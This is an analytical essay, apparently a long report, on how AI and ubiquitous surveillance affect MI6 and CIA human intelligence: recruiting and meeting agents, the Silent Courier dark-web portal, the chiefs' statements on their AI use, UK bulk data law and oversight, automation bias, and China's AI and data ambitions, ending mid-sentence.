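An officer first has to spot a person with access to secrets and find a way to approach them. If the person agrees to help, the two must meet and communicate, often for years. AI affects these stages in different ways.

AI has probably made spotting potential agents easier, as Moore suggested with his remark about kissing fewer frogs. It may also be changing whom the agencies look for. A former senior US intelligence official said that the person the CIA most wants to recruit in a Chinese embassy is the code clerk, not the ambassador, according to a Washington Post report republished by Stars and Stripes (2025). The clerk may have no idea what Xi Jinping thinks, but can help the US National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, get into the embassy's systems. Some of the best hacking therefore depends on a human agent. In September 2026 the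 CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that the agency needed different intelligence targets to compete with China as AI speeds up cyber operations, MeriTalk reported.

Approaching potential agents has become harder, above all for officers who travel under false names. A CIA officer could once cross borders "with a wallet full of aliases", according to a Wall Street Journal report that 9to5Mac summarised. Many border systems now record travellers' faces or fingerprints, which can link an officer who returns under a second name to the first. Almost everyone also accumulates personal records, which the report calls "digital dust", but a false identity has none from before it was created.

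Leaving no trail can be just as revealing. Station HYPO's *How the spy game will work when there's no place to hide* (2025), a repost of an essay by the Washington Post columnist David Ignatius, describes a case in the Middle East in which an algorithm reportedly exposed a network of agents by flagging unusual phone use. Aaron Brown, a former CIA officer, told Ignatius that "the more you try to hide, the more you stand out," though he would not discuss the case itself.

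All this makes an officer's cover, the ostensible reason for being in a country, more important. Mulligan argues that a security service can investigate every odd thing a suspected intelligence officer does, but can't do the same for everyone. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 100 foreign agents live in a city of ten million, and that an AI system flags 90% of them and one in a thousand of everybody else. It will flag 90 agents and about 10,000 innocent people, so fewer than one in a hundred of those flagged will be an agent. Now suppose the security service knows who the foreign officers are and searches only the 20,000 people who have been near one, a group that includes all the agents. The same system will flag 90 agents and about 20 innocent people, which is few enough for the service to investigate each one, and more than four in five will be agents.

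The same arithmetic that makes fakes hard for MI6 to catch therefore protects its agents, until somebody identifies the officers who run them. Mulligan recalls Harold Nicholson, a CIA instructor who sold the names of trainees to Moscow. The agency could manage the damage then, but Mulligan thinks a similar betrayal now could be catastrophic. In February 2025 the CIA itself created a smaller risk of this kind. To comply with an order to shrink the federal workforce, it sent another government office an unclassified email with the first name and last initial of everyone it had hired in the previous two years. One former official told the Washington Post that many of those officers' assignments were put on hold.

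It is harder to tell whether surveillance has already reduced recruitment. Another former official said that the CIA's recruitment of new agents had fallen by double-digit percentages since 2019, though the precise figures are secret. But the pandemic stopped the social gatherings where officers meet potential agents, and a former officer blamed headquarters for avoiding risky operations. Chinese authorities began destroying the CIA's network there in 2010, executing or imprisoning as many as two dozen agents. Some former officials trace the network's destruction to errors the agency made by recruiting too quickly. The decline in recruitment suggests that agents have become harder to find, but it doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from AI.

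### Meetings and messages

The bond Moore describes between officer and agent forms at meetings, which are also where cameras do the most harm. Beijing alone is thought to have more than a million cameras. Glenn Chafetz, who was the CIA's first chief of tradecraft and operational technology, told the Washington Post that a service such as China's could discover a meeting days or months later by running camera recordings through AI. An officer therefore has to be "perfect forever, before any op, during the op and forever after".

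The risk also accumulates. If each meeting has a 1% chance of leaving a trace that leads to the agent, and the chances are independent, an agent who attends 50 meetings has about a 40% chance of exposure. This estimate doesn't account for the risk from a past meeting growing over time. Recordings last, and new software may find patterns in them that software from five years ago could not, so an agent who stopped spying long ago can still become less safe.

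An officer and agent could communicate electronically instead, but this also leaves records. The Inspector General describes the head of an organised crime family who suspected an employee of informing for the FBI and searched the employee's call logs for numbers linked to law enforcement. The search required access to the phone records and patience, but no AI.

Mulligan expects AI to make electronic messages less secure. It could help attackers find flaws in encryption software or trick people into giving up access. It could also imitate a voice or face well enough that neither side could be sure who was at the other end. He concludes that spies will return to older, non-electronic ways of passing information, which he thinks AI will not easily distinguish from the ordinary behaviour of millions of people. This is plausible for an officer nobody suspects. But the older methods require people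 to go somewhere in person, where cameras may record them, and Mulligan himself expects small AI-controlled drones to follow known officers around the clock.

### Where CIA leaders agree with Moore

Burns agreed with Moore on the main point, writing that there will always be secrets only humans can collect and that technology had transformed human operations without making them irrelevant. *The Digital Case Officer* (2025) also argues that technology is good at monitoring what adversaries do, but only human sources can reliably reveal what they intend. It was published by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank concerned with technology and national security.

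The Americans have been much franker about the difficulty. Burns wrote that video cameras and face recognition had made spying "much harder", and that constant surveillance was an acute threat to officers meeting agents in hostile countries. He told NPR that smart cities and very capable Chinese intelligence together meant the CIA had to "transform our tradecraft", the methods spies use to work in secret. He set up a centre at the agency to deal with ubiquitous technical surveillance (UTS), but former officials told the Washington Post in 2025 that the problem remained unsolved.

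His successor, John Ratcliffe, was blunter at his Senate confirmation hearing in January 2025. "We all know that the human intelligence collection isn't where it needs to be," he said. Ratcliffe was seeking to run the agency, so he had a reason to say it needed repair, just as Moore had a reason to reassure potential agents. A few months after Ratcliffe took over, a senior US intelligence official said that human intelligence on China "has greatly improved", but outsiders can't check either claim.

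Some outsiders are even more pessimistic. SCSP believes that surveillance is making classic methods "untenably risky" and sometimes nearly impossible to carry out safely. *Intelligence in a Transparent World*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, describes traditional human intelligence methods as becoming "dangerously obsolete". Both assessments concern how officers work, and SCSP, at least, does not conclude that governments should stop recruiting agents.

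Burns also thought the CIA could use the technology against its rivals, who have to work among the same cameras. A recently retired CIA officer agreed, and said of Chinese and Russian spies that "they keep getting caught". This helps MI5 and the FBI, whose job is to catch foreign spies, but does little to protect MI6 officers and agents in China.

When CIA leaders sound confident about AI, they are usually talking about its use by analysts. Ellis announced in April 2026 that the agency had used AI to write an intelligence report for the first time (Defense One, 2026). He promised analysts AI "coworkers" that would help draft judgments and check them against the agency's standards, but would not do the thinking for them. Analysts can use such tools at headquarters, out of view of foreign cameras.

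### Silent Courier

MI6's most visible response is Silent Courier, the dark web portal that Moore launched in Istanbul. The dark web is a part of the internet that people reach through software designed to hide who and where they are. The government announced Silent Courier in a press release of 19 September 2025, *New dark web portal launched to recruit spies to support UK security*, and said it would make it easier for MI6 to recruit agents online. MI6 put instructions for reaching the portal on its YouTube channel.

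Moore first invited Russians with "truths to share and the courage to share them" to get in touch, then extended the offer to the rest of the world. The government's advance text mentioned terrorism, hostile spying and "global instability". The last of these could cover much of what a foreign official knows.

Normally an MI6 officer identifies a promising person and has to get near them, which may mean crossing a border under a false name. The portal lets volunteers approach MI6 themselves, without an officer in the same country. Moore's remark that many of MI6's best agents had been volunteers was therefore also an argument for the portal. He also called volunteers the "most highly motivated", which matters when officers cannot easily meet agents to keep up their courage.

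Volunteers take on some of the danger that officers used to face. MI6 acknowledged that using the portal is risky in some countries and published basic precautions. A person making contact for the first time has had no training and may have nobody to ask for advice.

The CIA had tried this in 2023, when it released a video telling Russians how to contact it on the dark web. Burns said people viewed the video 2.5 million times in the first week, according to The Cipher Brief's *The Discreet Work of CIA Director Bill Burns*. In May 2025 the CIA aimed two more videos at Chinese officials. Officials told the Washington Post that Russians had made contact because of the earlier videos, but would not say how many or whether any became useful agents. People can watch a video without contacting the CIA, so the view count is very weak evidence of recruitment. MI6 has published no results for Silent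 Courier.

The portal also makes it easier to send the false volunteers that Mulligan warned about. Until recently, each one required a real person with a prepared story. With AI, a hostile service could invent hundreds, each with a career, a grievance and convincing documents, and tie up MI6's staff even if they rejected every one. In *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 5 December 2026*, Metreweli (2026) told her Doha audience that "Technology makes deception cheap." She was talking about trust between countries and within societies, but the same problem affects MI6's portal.

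Someone who wants to help Britain also has to be sure they are contacting MI6 and not falling into a trap set by their own government, which could use AI to imitate a British officer. Publishing the contact instructions on a verified channel helps with the first contact but cannot guarantee that every later message is genuine.

Surveillance data may help MI6 expose some impostors who pose as volunteers. If real people leave digital traces, an invented person should have too few of them, as an officer's false identity does. AI can write a false life story in seconds, but it cannot as easily place years of matching records in databases that other organisations control. However, a hostile government controls many of its own country's databases and can also send a real official with a real past.

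Contact through the portal keeps MI6 and the agent away from cameras but leaves each unsure of the other. If Mulligan is right that wary people should trust meetings more than messages, meeting in person would remove much of that doubt, but it might also expose the agent.

### Fewer agents, each worth more

Susan Miller, who ran five CIA stations before she retired in 2024, accepts that there will be fewer agents. She told the Washington Post that she would rather have "one good agent" who attracts no attention than 20 mediocre ones, who could go to prison for something inconsequential. This fits Moore's claim that agents in the right places will matter more. Despite better surveillance, an agent already inside a ministry can still explain what the minister intends, answer a question from London or influence a decision. If such agents become rarer, each report should be worth more.

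But having fewer agents would weaken another part of Moore's case. He expected verified reports to become more valuable as fakes multiply, and one of the best ways to verify a report is to ask a second agent who learned of the matter independently. A service with only one agent in a ministry cannot do that and would have to rely more on intercepts and stolen files, which Moore wanted agents to supplement.

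The agents MI6 trusts most are also the most exposed. A source who has reported accurately for fifteen years has also left fifteen years of travel, payment and phone records for an AI system to search. The risk is greatest in states such as China, which the chiefs have accused of gathering data on a huge scale. MI6 now devotes more resources to China than to any other country.

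## How does MI6 say it uses AI?

The kind of analysis that helps a hostile service identify an agent from phone and travel records can also help MI6 find its own targets. Moore and Metreweli have both said that MI6 uses AI, but they have described how in only a few sentences, the most specific of which date from 2023 and 2024.

### Statements by the chiefs

Moore gave two examples of how MI6 uses AI in Prague on 19 July 2023. When his teams had to judge what someone was likely to do, they used AI to "augment – but not replace" their own view. They were also combining their skills with AI and bulk data to find and disrupt the flow of weapons to Russia for its war in Ukraine. Bulk data means large datasets, such as a telephone directory, in which most entries concern people of no intelligence interest.

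Moore said his teams were doing this "now", less than eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. They may not have been using anything like a chatbot, since programs that find patterns in large datasets are much older.

MI6's public account of its AI use expanded on 7 September 2024 to include generative AI, which writes text or makes images. In *Intelligence partnership helps the US and UK stay ahead*, a Financial Times article, Burns and Moore (2024) wrote that their agencies were using AI, "including generative AI", for tasks such as summarising, coming up with ideas and finding key information in large amounts of data. They were also training AI to help protect and "red team" their own operations. Red teaming means attacking a plan as an enemy would to find its weaknesses. They added that cloud computing helped their data scientists get the most from the data.

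The "we" in that article covers both the CIA and MI6, so readers cannot tell whether MI6 did everything on the list. The two men also did not explain how the red-teaming worked. One plausible method would be to give a model the records that a hostile service could collect about an officer's trip, and test whether it can distinguish the officer from ordinary travellers. If it can, MI6 could change the plan before the trip.

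Roula Khalaf, the newspaper's editor, interviewed both men on stage the same day. In the CIA's (2024) transcript, she told Moore that MI6 used AI to game out operations and predict behaviour, and asked whether it had built its own models or used ChatGPT. Moore replied that "you'd worry if you were just using ChatGPT", because everyone in the world could then see what MI6 was doing. He neither confirmed nor corrected her description, and did not say whose models MI6 used. His answer does not rule out a commercial model running on secure government computers.

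Moore then gave an example from counterterrorism. He said large language models are brilliant at wading through the internet's "ocean of extremist bilge" and distilling it into the vernacular that extremists use. Officers draw on this when they approach someone who may be involved in a terrorist group.

This is more specific than anything in the article, and it describes using a language model to help recruit agents. An officer still makes the approach, but software has helped shape what the officer says. Moore's later remark about kissing fewer frogs was only about choosing whom to approach.

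Metreweli has been less specific. In her first speech as chief, on 15 December 2025, she called AI "a domain in which we will excel" and said that MI6 would use it to "augment, not replace, our human skills", but she named no task that AI was already doing. She also wanted officers to be fluent in the programming language Python.

In Doha a year later, she said MI6 had adopted AI early, both to spot threats and to understand the technology (Constantin, *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*, 2026). She did not say when it started. Moore's Prague speech shows that MI6 was using AI by mid-2023, which would be early for chatbots but not for AI in general.

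She also said "we're with the labs" (Pylas and Eastwood, *British spy chief warns of AI peril and cyber disruption ahead*, 2026). This could mean that MI6 buys models from AI companies, tests them or only talks to the people who build them. She said it alongside a remark about being in the room for debates on safety, so she may have been describing how MI6 learns about AI rather than where it gets its tools.

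### An invented example of tracing weapons

Neither chief has explained how AI and bulk data would expose a weapons shipment. The example below, including its numbers, is invented to illustrate one way to do this.

Ukrainian investigators find a Western navigation chip in the wreckage of a Russian missile. The manufacturer sold that batch of chips to a distributor in a country that still trades freely with Russia. In the surrounding region, 40,000 companies deal in electronics, and MI6 wants to identify the 50 that secretly supply Russian arms factories.

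1. Software links company records, shipping data and payments. It works out that two spellings of a name belong to the same director, for instance, or that three firms with different owners share a telephone number.
2. A model ranks the companies by how suspicious their links are. A firm might score highly because somebody founded it a month after new sanctions, it imports more chips than its sales could pay for, and it sends them to a customer with no factory.
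3. An officer studies the 200 companies at the top of the list, looks for innocent explanations and chooses a few to pursue.
4. An agent who works in one firm's warehouse reports that staff are relabelling the crates and sending them to Russia.

If 40 of the 50 real suppliers are among the top 200 companies, the ranking saves a great deal of work. An officer would have to examine about five companies on the list to find one supplier, compared with about 800 picked at random. But the other 160 companies on the list are innocent. One may belong to a Russian who moved abroad to escape the war and started a business there, which would look suspicious in the data but ordinary to someone who knew him. The ten suppliers that the model missed are probably the most careful ones.

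The agent's report matters because a company on the list has only a 20% chance of being guilty. Suppose the agent is nine times as likely to report smuggling when it is happening as when it is not, the same ratio as in the earlier example about fakes. The report then raises the chance to about 69%, which would justify more work on the company but hardly justify asking a friendly government to seize its cargo. A second, independent source of the same quality would raise the chance to about 95%.

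The chiefs' statements support the outline of this example and very few of its details.

| Part of the example | What the chiefs have said | What is inference |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Moore said MI6 was disrupting the flow of weapons to Russia | That MI6 traces components as well as finished weapons |
| Data | He said it used "bulk data" | That this includes company, shipping and payment records |
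| Ranking | Burns and Moore said AI helps to identify key information | That a model scores companies by suspicion |
| Officer's judgement | Moore said teams combine their own skills with AI | That an officer reviews every name before MI6 acts |
| Agent's confirmation | He said verified reports from agents would be worth more | That MI6 asks agents to check what AI has found |

Two of Moore's other remarks make the example more plausible, though he did not connect either with AI. In Istanbul he said that electronic components made in China end up in Russian missiles. On stage with Burns he said MI6 was "very focused" on the "ghost ships" that help Russia get around sanctions.

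### Where MI6 gets its technology

Moore's farewell address in Istanbul gives the fullest account of where MI6 gets its technology. He said useful technology comes from universities, start-ups, large technology companies and international partnerships, as well as from MI6's own "brilliant in-house technologists". As Q, Metreweli had spent four years delivering new technology to the officers who run agents. Moore thought she was good at it because she understood human intelligence so well.

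Much of the work with outsiders goes through HMGCC, His Majesty's Government Communications Centre, which Moore described as the UK's National Security Engineering Centre. It makes equipment and software for secret work. Asked on stage for his favourite spy gadget, Moore recalled that Alan Turing had worked for the organisation and turned a room-sized American system for secure speech into one that fitted in a suitcase. (He placed this before Turing's time at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. Turing in fact did it later in the war, after his main codebreaking work.)

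HMGCC also runs a co-creation centre in Milton Keynes, where its engineers work with experts from outside government. The centre publishes problems and invites companies and academics to propose solutions. It has typically offered up to £60,000 for about twelve weeks' work, enough for a prototype but not for a large AI system. Moore said that publishing problems this way had brought "a fantastic response".

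The problems published in these notices may not have come from MI6, because HMGCC works for the whole of British national security. A company can win the work without learning who will use its product.

HMGCC pays for solutions to particular problems, while the National Security Strategic Investment Fund invests in companies. Moore named quantum computing, AI and synthetic biology among the fund's fields, and hoped that some of the companies would become "unicorns", start-ups worth more than a billion dollars. He said Britain had largely copied the idea from In-Q-Tel, the CIA's investment arm. An investment in an AI company is evidence that someone in government thought its technology promising, but not that MI6 uses it.

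The cloud computing that Burns and Moore mentioned costs far more than a prototype. In October 2021 the Financial Times reported that GCHQ had arranged for Amazon Web Services to host secret material for all three British agencies, partly so that they could make more use of AI. If the report is right, Amazon may be MI6's most important AI supplier, and much of what MI6 can do with AI depends on decisions made by GCHQ and an American company.

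In December 2025 Metreweli said that MI6's partnerships with HMGCC and the fund would become "even more important", because no single organisation can prevail alone in the "digital battleground". In the same speech she said MI6 wants to recruit data scientists, engineers and behavioural experts, among others. The interest in behavioural experts suggests that MI6 still wants to predict how people will act, though it would need such experts to recruit agents anyway.

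### What the law allows

Moore promised in Prague that MI6 and its allies would master the "ethical and safe use of AI". British law has some rules that make this promise more concrete, but most of them govern the data rather than the AI.

The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 governs bulk personal datasets, which contain personal information about a number of people, most of whom are not of interest to the agency and are unlikely to become so. MI6 needs a warrant to keep or examine such a dataset. A minister issues the warrant, and a judicial commissioner, who is a serving or retired senior judge, must approve it. MI6 must have a good reason to hold the data, and the intrusion must be proportionate to that reason.

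Parliament relaxed some of these rules in the Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024. Since 14 October 2024, a lighter regime has covered datasets in which people have "low or no" reasonable expectation of privacy, such as public registers and published articles. The head of an agency, or an official acting for them, can authorise the agency to keep such a dataset without asking a minister. A judicial commissioner approves each category of data in advance, and datasets in an approved category need no separate judicial approval.

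The change matters for AI because developers train models on large collections of ordinary material. Under the old rules, an agency needed the same kind of warrant for a set of news articles as for a set of bank records. The government argued that this made public data, including data for machine learning, too slow to obtain.

The 2024 act also doubled the life of an ordinary bulk dataset warrant, from six months to twelve, but it added some controls. An agency now needs a warrant to examine a bulk dataset held by another organisation, and agency heads must report to the Secretary of State every year on the datasets they hold under the lighter regime.

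In the invented example, different rules would apply to each dataset. A public register of company directors would probably qualify for the lighter regime. Payment records that identify individuals would need a full warrant. Data on ships and cargoes that named no people would not be a bulk personal dataset. MI6 could learn much more about a director by combining these datasets than from any one of them, so it matters whether the officials who authorise a harmless dataset consider what an AI system could do with it alongside the others.

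None of these rules sets a minimum accuracy for a model that ranks people. A judge has some room to ask about accuracy when assessing proportionality, since a search that flags thousands of innocent people is harder to justify. But the judge is approving the use of data, and MI6 could replace the model that searches it while the same warrant is in force.

### Who inspects MI6

The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) checks whether the agencies keep to these rules. Its inspectors can look at MI6's records, so they are much better able to check than the public is. According to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019*, inspectors examined those records to check that MI6 needed each range of datasets it held. MI6 did not collect communications data in bulk itself in 2018 or 2019, but it could use some that GCHQ and MI5 had acquired.

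The inspectors had also seen evidence that MI6 needed to make most of its datasets available to all its "mission areas", the teams working on different subjects. IPCO accepted this as lawful and the most effective way to use the data. It found that MI6's safeguards appeared to comply with the law, and planned a deeper inspection for 2020 after problems with data at MI5. This was before generative AI, but the arrangement suits AI well, because a system can find a link between a smuggler and a terrorist only if it can search the data on both.

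In spring 2025 IPCO (2025) published two documents on AI and investigatory powers, the legal powers that public bodies use to gather information secretly. *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2024 Annual Report* lists the oversight of AI among the main issues in IPCO's report for 2024, along with continued concern about outdated computer systems for managing intercepted material. IPCO did not say those systems were MI6's, but some British authorities are still struggling with technology much older than AI.

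The government laid that report before Parliament on 16 December 2025, the day after Metreweli promised that MI6 would excel at AI. The accompanying statement, in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 16th December 2025* (2025), described the report as positive about how authorities had used their powers. The report covers more than 600 authorities, including police forces, so a good overall result is weak evidence about MI6's use of AI.

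Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) oversees the agencies' policies, spending, administration and operations, according to its *ISC Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025). That remit is wider than IPCO's. IPCO can ask whether MI6 had lawful authority to search a dataset, while the ISC can also ask whether an AI system was worth the money or has changed how officers work. But under the Justice and Security Act 2013, the ISC generally cannot investigate an ongoing operation unless the prime minister asks it to or the agency volunteers the information.

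### Testing "augment, not replace"

Moore and Metreweli used almost the same phrase more than two years apart, but Moore was talking about officers' judgement of how people might act, and Metreweli about human skills in general. Neither promised to keep the same number of officers. AI could augment officers' skills and still reduce the number MI6 needs, for example by letting one officer do the work of three. Burns was more careful on stage when he said that AI would not replace the CIA's "best human analysts", which leaves open whether it would replace others.

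The phrase also does not specify how much an officer's judgement contributes. Metreweli urged developers in Doha to keep humans involved in all key decisions. MI6 could follow that advice by having an officer approve every recommendation, but the officer might still agree with the software almost every time.

Psychologists call the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice automation bias. People may follow a wrong recommendation despite having evidence against it, or miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. An officer in the invented example could make either mistake, by pursuing an innocent company near the top of the list or by never looking at a guilty one ranked 5,000th. People also sometimes ignore a machine's good advice, especially after seeing a machine make a mistake.

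Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

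MI6's officers might do better, because they spend their careers judging whether to believe what they hear. But they often get worse feedback. A hospital can usually find out later whether a patient had cancer, whereas if AI advises against approaching an official and the officer agrees, MI6 may never learn whether that official would have said yes.

Research on people working with AI raises the more awkward question of whether MI6 would do some tasks better with people or AI alone. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone analysed 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, so the AI did "augment" them, but they did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI at a task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the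 AI was better. It also tended to fall short of the better of the two on tasks that involved making a decision, and did better on those that involved creating something.

These results were averages over many kinds of task, and most of the AI systems were weaker than those of 2026. Still, they suggest a possible drawback to "augment, not replace". Moore accepted in Prague that AI might come to predict behaviour better than people can. If it did, an officer who sometimes overruled it could make MI6's predictions less accurate. MI6 might still want the officer to decide, because somebody has to answer to ministers and judges for a decision that could get an agent killed. That would be a good reason, but it is different from claiming that human judgement improves the result.

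The phrase fits some of the uses the chiefs described better than others. An officer who knows the subject can check a model's distillation of extremist slang and discard what sounds wrong. But nobody can check what a model left out of a summary of thousands of documents without reading them, and AI was useful because nobody had time to do that.

MI6 could make its claim testable without naming an agent or describing an operation. It would need to disclose:

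- how accurate officers are alone, how accurate the AI is alone, and how accurate they are together, on the same past cases
- how often officers overrule the AI, and how often they are right to do so
- whether officers record their own view before they see the AI's
- whether anyone checks a sample of the people and companies that the AI ranked low
- which decisions, if any, the software makes without an officer

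Even the rate at which officers overrule AI would be informative. Suppose AI makes 1,000 recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and officers reject ten. Even if all ten rejections are right, 90 mistakes get through. MI6 could reasonably worry that publishing such figures would help an adversary work out how to fool its systems. It could instead give them to the ISC in private, and the committee could then tell the public whether officers are exercising the judgement that their chiefs describe.

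## What did the chiefs say about China's technological ambitions?

British law limits how MI6 may use bulk data, and Moore acknowledged in Prague that such limits have drawbacks. He said some countries, such as China, had advantages in AI that Britain could never match "or would never wish to".

### China in the Prague speech

Moore said, without giving figures, that MI6 devoted more resources to China than to anywhere else, even with Russia at war in Europe. Burns wrote six months later that the CIA had more than doubled China's share of its budget in two years. According to The Record's *Head of MI6 warns that China is setting ‘data traps’ for partners*, Moore said MI6's focus on China was partly due to the need to understand "both the intent and capability of the Chinese government". He also repeated the Foreign Secretary's view that Britain had to engage with China, because nobody could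 address any important international problem without it.

He then warned about Chinese deals that look too good to be true. He said a country that hands its data to another state risks falling into a "data trap" that dilutes its sovereignty and leaves it vulnerable. For example, he said that when China sold Covid vaccines abroad, it "often ensured" that the buyers would have to share their vaccination data with Beijing.

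Later in the speech he said that AI "in its current form" needs colossal volumes of data, and that the more a country has, the faster it can teach its machines. He said China had added to its immense domestic datasets by "hoovering up others abroad", and that its authorities were "not hugely troubled" by personal privacy.

Moore contrasted this with the British agencies' people, values, technology and partnerships. He said Britain also had more technology companies, leading universities and research centres in one place than anywhere else in Europe, and he thought free societies got more out of talented people. The comparison with Europe is flattering because it leaves out the United States and China, where most of the leading AI companies are. Google has owned Britain's best-known AI laboratory, DeepMind, since 2014.

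### Does more data give a country the lead?

The quality of a language model depends on its training data, the computing power available to train it, the training algorithms, and the people who design those algorithms. Moore named data as China's advantage. He did not mention computer chips, although the United States had been restricting sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022.

Data and computing power have to grow together. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and found that developers should increase model size and training text in equal proportion. The computing power required is roughly proportional to the product of the two, so doubling both takes about four times as much. To test the rule, they trained a model a quarter the size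 of an earlier one on more than four times as much text, using about the same computing power, and the smaller model performed better.

Moore could cite that result as support, because the earlier model had too little data. But a country that doubles its data without adding chips gets only part of the benefit.

Camera footage and payment records from China's 1.4 billion people do little to teach a language model to write software or prove theorems. Models learn those skills mostly from web pages, books and computer code, which American companies can collect as easily as Chinese ones. In Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use, more than 40% of the pages are in English and only about 5% are in Chinese.

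The claim is better supported for narrower systems. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), by Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, found that Chinese face-recognition companies whose government contracts gave them access to more surveillance data went on to produce more software, including commercial products. The Record also describes a case in which Britain's GCHQ complained that others had beaten it to a new tool for disrupting terrorists, because it could not lawfully obtain a dataset to train the model in time. Spy agencies use many such systems, so Moore's claim was stronger for surveillance than for frontier AI.

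The Chinese company DeepSeek is a good test case for frontier AI. It trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on about 2,000 Nvidia H800 chips. Nvidia had weakened these chips to comply with American export rules, and Washington later banned their export to China too. DeepSeek said the final training run cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Its R1 model, released in January 2025, roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests. R1 learned to reason largely by attempting problems with checkable answers and reinforcing whatever worked. A model trained this way generates much of its own practice material, so a large store of other people's records matters less.

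So clever algorithms made up for some of the missing chips but, according to the people doing the work, not all of them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then the technical leader of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at less than 20%. He said that the American companies could devote huge amounts of computing to research, while his team used most of its own to serve customers. Both men had an interest in blaming the shortage of chips, but neither complained of a shortage of data or suggested that China's supply of it would put them ahead.

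The evidence on talent is mixed. MacroPolo, an American think tank, studied researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. Of those it ranked in the top fifth, 47% had taken their first degree in China and 18% in the United States, but 42% were working in the United States and 28% in China. That supports Moore's view that free societies attract talented people. He also made a stronger claim, quoting John Stuart Mill's line that genius can breathe freely only "in an atmosphere of freedom". DeepSeek is evidence against that claim, because researchers at the Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of the people who wrote its papers had never studied or worked outside China.

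China has about four times as many people as the United States, but its larger population has not given it the lead in AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. They were still some months behind at the end of 2026. The United States has also loosened its chip policy. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its more powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. These sales would probably help Chinese laboratories more than another foreign dataset would.

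China leads in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. Alibaba said in August 2026 that its Qwen models had been downloaded more than 3 billion times in six months, more than the open models from Meta and Google, according to *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China* (Lin, 2026). Automated systems download the same model repeatedly, so downloads are a poor guide to the number of users. Moore had presented openness as the biggest advantage of free societies, but by 2026 Chinese companies were giving away models of a kind that the leading American laboratories kept to themselves.

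### The data trap and the vaccine claim

Moore used the phrase "data trap" well before his Prague speech. The BBC's *MI6 boss warns of China 'debt traps and data traps'* reported on a radio interview he gave in 2021, shortly before his first speech as chief. According to his definition, printed in the Jersey Evening Post, if a country gives another access to "really critical data about your society", its sovereignty will erode because it no longer controls that data.

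He modelled the idea on the "debt trap", in which a country that cannot repay Chinese loans gives China the use of a port. Scholars such as Deborah Brautigam dispute that China lends with this aim. The comparison is also inexact, because a country can repay a loan but cannot take back data that someone else has copied.

Moore did not explain how the loss of data leads to a loss of sovereignty. A health ministry might, for example, share a register of names, birth dates and identity numbers. A foreign intelligence service could match these with stolen travel or phone records, learn where a minister's family lives or who has a serious illness, and use that to apply pressure. It could also catch MI6 officers whose false identities were missing from the register.

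Good evidence supports Moore's broader claim that China gathers data abroad. In 2020, American prosecutors charged four members of the Chinese military with stealing the personal data of about 145 million people from Equifax, a credit agency. In March 2024, eight months after the Prague speech, the British government said that a Chinese state-affiliated group was highly likely to have hacked the Electoral Commission, whose registers held the names and addresses of about 40 million people. China denied both accusations.

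There is much less public evidence for the vaccine claim. Moore did not name a country, a contract or a type of record. A "vaccination data-set" could be a file on every citizen or a weekly count of doses, and only the first would be much of a trap.

Chinese vaccine makers certainly received some data. China had so few infections by mid-2020 that they had to run their large trials abroad, in countries such as Brazil, Turkey and Indonesia, and like any company they needed the results. But trials involve thousands of volunteers, not whole populations, and joining one is different from agreeing to share data as a condition of buying vaccines. Western companies made data agreements too. Israel promised Pfizer nationwide figures on the effects of its vaccine and published a redacted version of the agreement, so outsiders could see that it covered aggregate data. Moore may have seen Chinese contracts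 that went further, but he gave his listeners no way to check whether such contracts existed.

Chinese officials have rejected the whole idea. In 2021 the embassy in London accused Moore of "peddling fake news", according to Lokmat Times' *China accuses MI6 chief of pushing 'fake news'* (2021). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, then made a spoof spy film that presented the data trap as a "pathetic" excuse for British intelligence to ask for more money. Moore thanked the makers for the "unexpected free publicity", according to City AM's *MI6 chief thanks China for ‘free publicity’*.

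After Moore's Prague speech, the Chinese embassy called his accusations groundless and slanderous. *UK is still content to stay in US' pocket* (2023), an editorial in the state newspaper China Daily, quoted that reply and called the claims about data traps "malicious fabrications", but did not mention vaccines. Such a general denial is about as hard to test as the accusation. Beijing could have answered Moore more effectively by publishing the contracts.

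### What became of the rules Moore quoted

In Prague, Moore welcomed one piece of Chinese policy, the draft AI regulations, which he said emphasised "veracity, accuracy, objectivity and diversity". He agreed with them and said, "Let's make those fine words a reality not a slogan."

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, had published the draft in April 2023 and replaced it with final rules on 13 July, six days before Moore spoke. The final rules took effect on 15 August.

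The draft required companies to guarantee the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data, which nobody could do for trillions of words. The final rules keep Moore's four words but only require companies to take effective measures to improve those qualities. Both versions also require a model's output to reflect "core socialist values" and forbid it to incite people to subvert state power or overturn the socialist system, so an accurate answer can be illegal.

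Companies whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register with the regulator. By the end of 2024 it had registered 302 generative AI services. Technical guidance from February 2024 explains how companies should test their models:

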